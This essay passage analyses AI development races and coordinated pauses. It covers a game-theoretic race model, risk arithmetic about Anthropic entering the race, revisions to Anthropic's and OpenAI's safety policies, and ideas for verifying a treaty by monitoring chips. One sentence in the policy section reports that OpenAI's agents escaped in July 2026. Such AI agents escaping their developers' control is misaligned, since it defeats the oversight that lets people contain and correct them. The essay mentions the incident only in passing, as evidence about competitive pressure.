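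American cigarette companies once had a problem much like the one AI companies describe. Each spent heavily on television advertising, partly to keep up with the others, and a company that stopped alone risked losing customers. In 1969 the companies offered to leave television and radio together if Congress would protect them from antitrust law. Congress banned the advertisements from January 1971 instead, and the industry's spending on advertising and promotion fell by about 30% that year. (The companies had another reason to accept a ban, since regulators had been making broadcasters carry anti-smoking messages to balance the advertisements.)

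Matching AI companies with cigarette companies instead of vapes would therefore make the tobacco comparison fit better, but it would also change the lesson. The advertising ban is an example of rivals stopping together when none wanted to stop alone, which is what advocates of a coordinated pause want.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of competition between AI developers. It works as follows:

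- There are *n* teams, and each has a random level of skill between 0 and *μ*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* measures enmity, so if *e* is 1, a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

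The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing only its own level of safety. Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. Each team then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If it gives up a small amount of safety, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

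*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If this is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, more teams or more enmity mean less safety. The table applies the model's formulas with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, so differences in skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Number of teams | Risk if no team knows anyone's skill | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
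|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of teams' skills usually makes the race more dangerous. When skills are public, the leading team can see how close the second team is and gives up just enough safety to stay ahead. With enmity (*e*) at 1, a team that leads by 0.3 takes only 30% of full precautions, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Lowering *e* from 1 to 0.5 would cut the risk with five uninformed teams from 60% to 20%.

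However, adding teams can reduce the risk if skill matters enough and each team knows only its own skill, because a weak team that takes chances is then less likely to win. Public information can also be safer than private information when both enmity and the importance of skill are low.

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model also leaves out the kind of company careful builders have in mind. All its teams are equally hostile and equally worried about disaster, and none can share safety research or persuade a government to regulate the others. So it can't refute the careful builders' argument, but it shows why they need to prove that an extra competitor does more good than harm.

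It also points to a drawback of openness. AI companies publish test scores that show rivals how close the race is, and even a careful company adds to this when it reports what its models can do. Such reports may still be worthwhile if they help governments act. Inspections under a pause are different, because a company has less reason to hurry once it learns that its rival has stopped.

### When joining the race changes nothing

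Suppose, as one participant in an online argument about Anthropic did, that powerful AI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if Anthropic builds it first and a 30% chance if another company does. Anthropic would halve the risk only if it were certain to build it first and its presence changed nothing else.

Now suppose that without Anthropic there is a 60% chance that anyone builds powerful AI, and that otherwise no catastrophe happens. The total risk is

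60% × 30% = 18%

If Anthropic joins, suppose it wins half the time, but the extra competition and investment raise the chance that somebody builds powerful AI to 80%. The total risk is then

80% × (½ × 15% + ½ × 30%) = 80% × 22.5% = 18%

The careful company has cut the danger of the first powerful AI by a quarter but made that AI a third more likely to exist, so the overall risk is unchanged. The next table keeps the 15%, 30% and 60% figures and changes Anthropic's chance of winning. Anthropic's entry makes the world less safe if it raises the chance that somebody builds powerful AI above the figure in the last column.

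| Anthropic's chance of winning | Average risk if somebody builds | Break-even chance that somebody builds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.5% | 63% |
| 25% | 26.3% | 69% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 80% |
| 75% | 18.8% | 96% |

Nobody knows any of these inputs. Sales and test scores give some idea of who is ahead, but the 15% and 30% are guesses about systems that don't exist, and no one can observe a world without Anthropic to check the 60%. The result depends heavily on that last figure. If somebody were certain to build powerful AI either way, Anthropic's entry would reduce the risk from 30% to 22.5%, which helps explain why careful builders rely so much on the claim that AI is coming regardless. Even then, Anthropic could do harm by making powerful AI come sooner, before safety researchers are ready.

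Anthropic's entry might also change how dangerous its rivals are. If they copied its safety methods and their risk fell from 30% to 25%, the total would be 16% instead of 18%. If they did less safety work to keep up and their risk rose to 40%, the total would be 22%. Careful builders expect the first effect, and the race model predicts something like the second. Both could happen at once, for instance if rivals copied an easy safeguard but spent less time testing.

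The example also treats the first powerful AI as the only one that matters. If the other companies built theirs a year later, Anthropic's success would protect people only if it made those systems safer, stopped them or helped people defend against them.

Leaving the race would not simply undo the effects of Anthropic joining it, because rivals would keep what they had learned from Anthropic and could hire its staff. If its departure reduced the chance that somebody builds powerful AI only from 80% to 75%, the total risk would rise from 18% to 22.5%. Someone could therefore think that founding Anthropic was a mistake and that closing it now would be another. Some pause advocates expect closing to reduce that chance much more, because a very valuable company that closed for fear of killing everyone would alarm governments and its rivals' employees. In this example, closing would reduce the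 total risk only if it brought the chance that somebody builds powerful AI below 60%.

The comparison with vaping partly holds here. In the total-harm formula for tobacco, extra use can also cancel a gain in safety, though researchers can at least count new vapers.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety policy offers some evidence on whether competition weakens restraint. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy set capability levels and the safeguards each required. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic was supposed to pause, whatever its rivals did. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026.

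Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, gives the reason as "a collective action problem". The total risk depends on several developers. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, Anthropic argues, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. So it now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it makes some promises that depend on its competitors:

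| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that it has contained the risk, while it keeps a significant lead |
| All rivals at that level have strong safety measures | To match or exceed their measures, and to delay until it can |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

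A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up its own development.

The table has no row for a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is the situation careful developers fear most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table doesn't cover, but that is much weaker than the old commitment. In the race model, too, a team needs a large lead to be safe and still win.

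This looks like good evidence that competition erodes restraint, though Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected to need the freedom later, not because keeping it had already made it lose the lead. One executive told *TIME* at the time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. But Anthropic also writes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

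There are other explanations. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi suggests that Anthropic may already have been relying on its own judgement, in which case it is mostly admitting this in the new text. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks the company was showing customers and investors that it is "open for business". Anthropic also says it found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for future models. That is a reason to change the lists, but it doesn't explain why the promise now depends on rivals.

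Anthropic had already loosened its old promise once without mentioning competitors. In May 2025, it decided that its next security standard did not need to protect against sophisticated insiders, and about a week later it released the first model covered by that standard. It said the dangers in question did not call for such protection. That may be true, but the timing shows how easily a company can revise its own rules.

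The new policy is stricter in some other ways. Anthropic must publish regular reports on its models' risks and let outside experts review some of the reports. These duties help outsiders see what the company is doing, but they don't oblige it to stop.

OpenAI made a similar change earlier, announcing in April 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The evidence that competition discourages restraint is stronger when two companies give the same excuse. Competition doesn't rule out every unilateral stop, since OpenAI paused its training after its agents escaped in July 2026. But that was a short pause after an embarrassing accident, and a long pause before any accident would be much harder.

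### Stopping alone and stopping together

People sometimes cite Carl Shulman, who helped to build the race model, as an opponent of pausing, but like Carlsmith he treats unilateral and coordinated pauses differently. He said in an interview that he hadn't signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month halt because he thought a pause would be worth more later, when AI was closer to being dangerous, and that a voluntary pause too early could waste the chance. He would rather have spent political effort on alignment research and on helping governments to supervise companies. But he said he might think differently about a binding agreement backed by all the great powers. One pause campaigner reports that he later told her he had meant that unilateral pauses would be bad, though in the interview he also objected to the timing.

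Carlsmith distinguishes two ways for a company to stop alone. It can "burn a lead", which means using up its advantage over rivals on safety work, or it can drop out and fall behind. Anthropic has promised to burn its lead when it is well ahead. That could help a great deal if the lead were two years, but would help little if it were two months.

Carlsmith thinks the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. Carlsmith imagines two countries, where the risk of extinction is 50% if yours builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes.

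To turn this into a game, suppose your country values a world that it leads at 1, a world that its rival leads at 0.5, a shared world at 0.75 and extinction at 0. Suppose also that each country wins half the time if both rush. Your country's expected values are then:

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You go slowly | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Your country does better by rushing if its rival rushes, and by going slowly if its rival goes slowly, even without a treaty to punish cheating. If the rival sees the game the same way, the two countries can end up both rushing or both going slowly, depending on what each expects the other to do. This is why Carlsmith warns that distrust of rivals can be self-fulfilling.

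The result depends on how much danger each government sees. One that put the risk from rushing at 5% would value rushing alone at 0.95 and would rush even if its rival were willing to wait. Good inspections wouldn't persuade such a government to sign the agreement, because it would rather race. Evidence of danger might persuade it, so careful builders and pause advocates share an interest in producing that evidence.

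### Could governments enforce an agreement?

Even willing governments would want to check on each other. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a biological weapons treaty that had no inspection system, then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. The 1987 treaty on ground-launched missiles let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's sites, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. An agreement on AI would have to cover chips, which inspectors could check somewhat as they did missiles, and research, which would be easier to hide, like the work of a secret laboratory.

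The prospects for monitoring chips are fairly good. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them. Carlsmith mentions proposals for chips that report their location, connect only to approved machines or certify what kind of training they have done. He also suggests building approved data centres where other countries could easily attack them if the agreement collapsed. That might deter cheating, but it could also turn a dispute about inspections into a war.

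Better algorithms would gradually weaken any limit on chips. The central estimate is that they halve the computing power needed for a given capability every eight months, but the range is five to 14 months. A secret project with a tenth of the leaders' computing power might therefore catch up in about 17 months or need almost four years. At the central estimate, governments would have to cut the permitted size of a training run to an eighth of the original limit after two years, and to less than a hundredth after five, to keep the same level of capability out of reach. The limit would eventually cover computers that many universities and ordinary businesses own.

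A government can deter most of this research at home by making it illegal, as governments already do with chemical weapons research. It would have much more trouble confirming that a rival government wasn't secretly paying for the same work. Carlsmith is therefore more hopeful about national regulation than about an international agreement. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties.

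Countries sometimes hold back from a technology without a treaty. In her essay for AI Impacts, Katja Grace points out that hardly anyone clones people or edits the genes of babies, although a country that did so might gain an advantage. China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes. Grace also lists geoengineering and several kinds of medical research that governments or scientists have slowed out of caution. These cases show that useful technologies don't always arrive as fast as they could. But none of them promised the quick profits or military power that AI does, so they are only modest grounds for optimism.

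The United States and China matter most to any agreement, and their record up to 2025 was mixed. In November 2023, Britain persuaded both to sign a declaration at Bletchley Park that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A year later, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the United States had been restricting China's access to advanced chips since 2022, and in July 2025 it called its national AI plan "Winning the Race". That month, China proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation.

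Britain has less power over the outcome, since Google owns DeepMind, the leading AI company based there. The British government can still bring the others together and offer the expertise of its AI Security Institute. However, in February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign a broader declaration in Paris that China had signed. None of these declarations limited anyone's computing power or let inspectors into a data centre. A stronger agreement would need the tools that the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories asked for.
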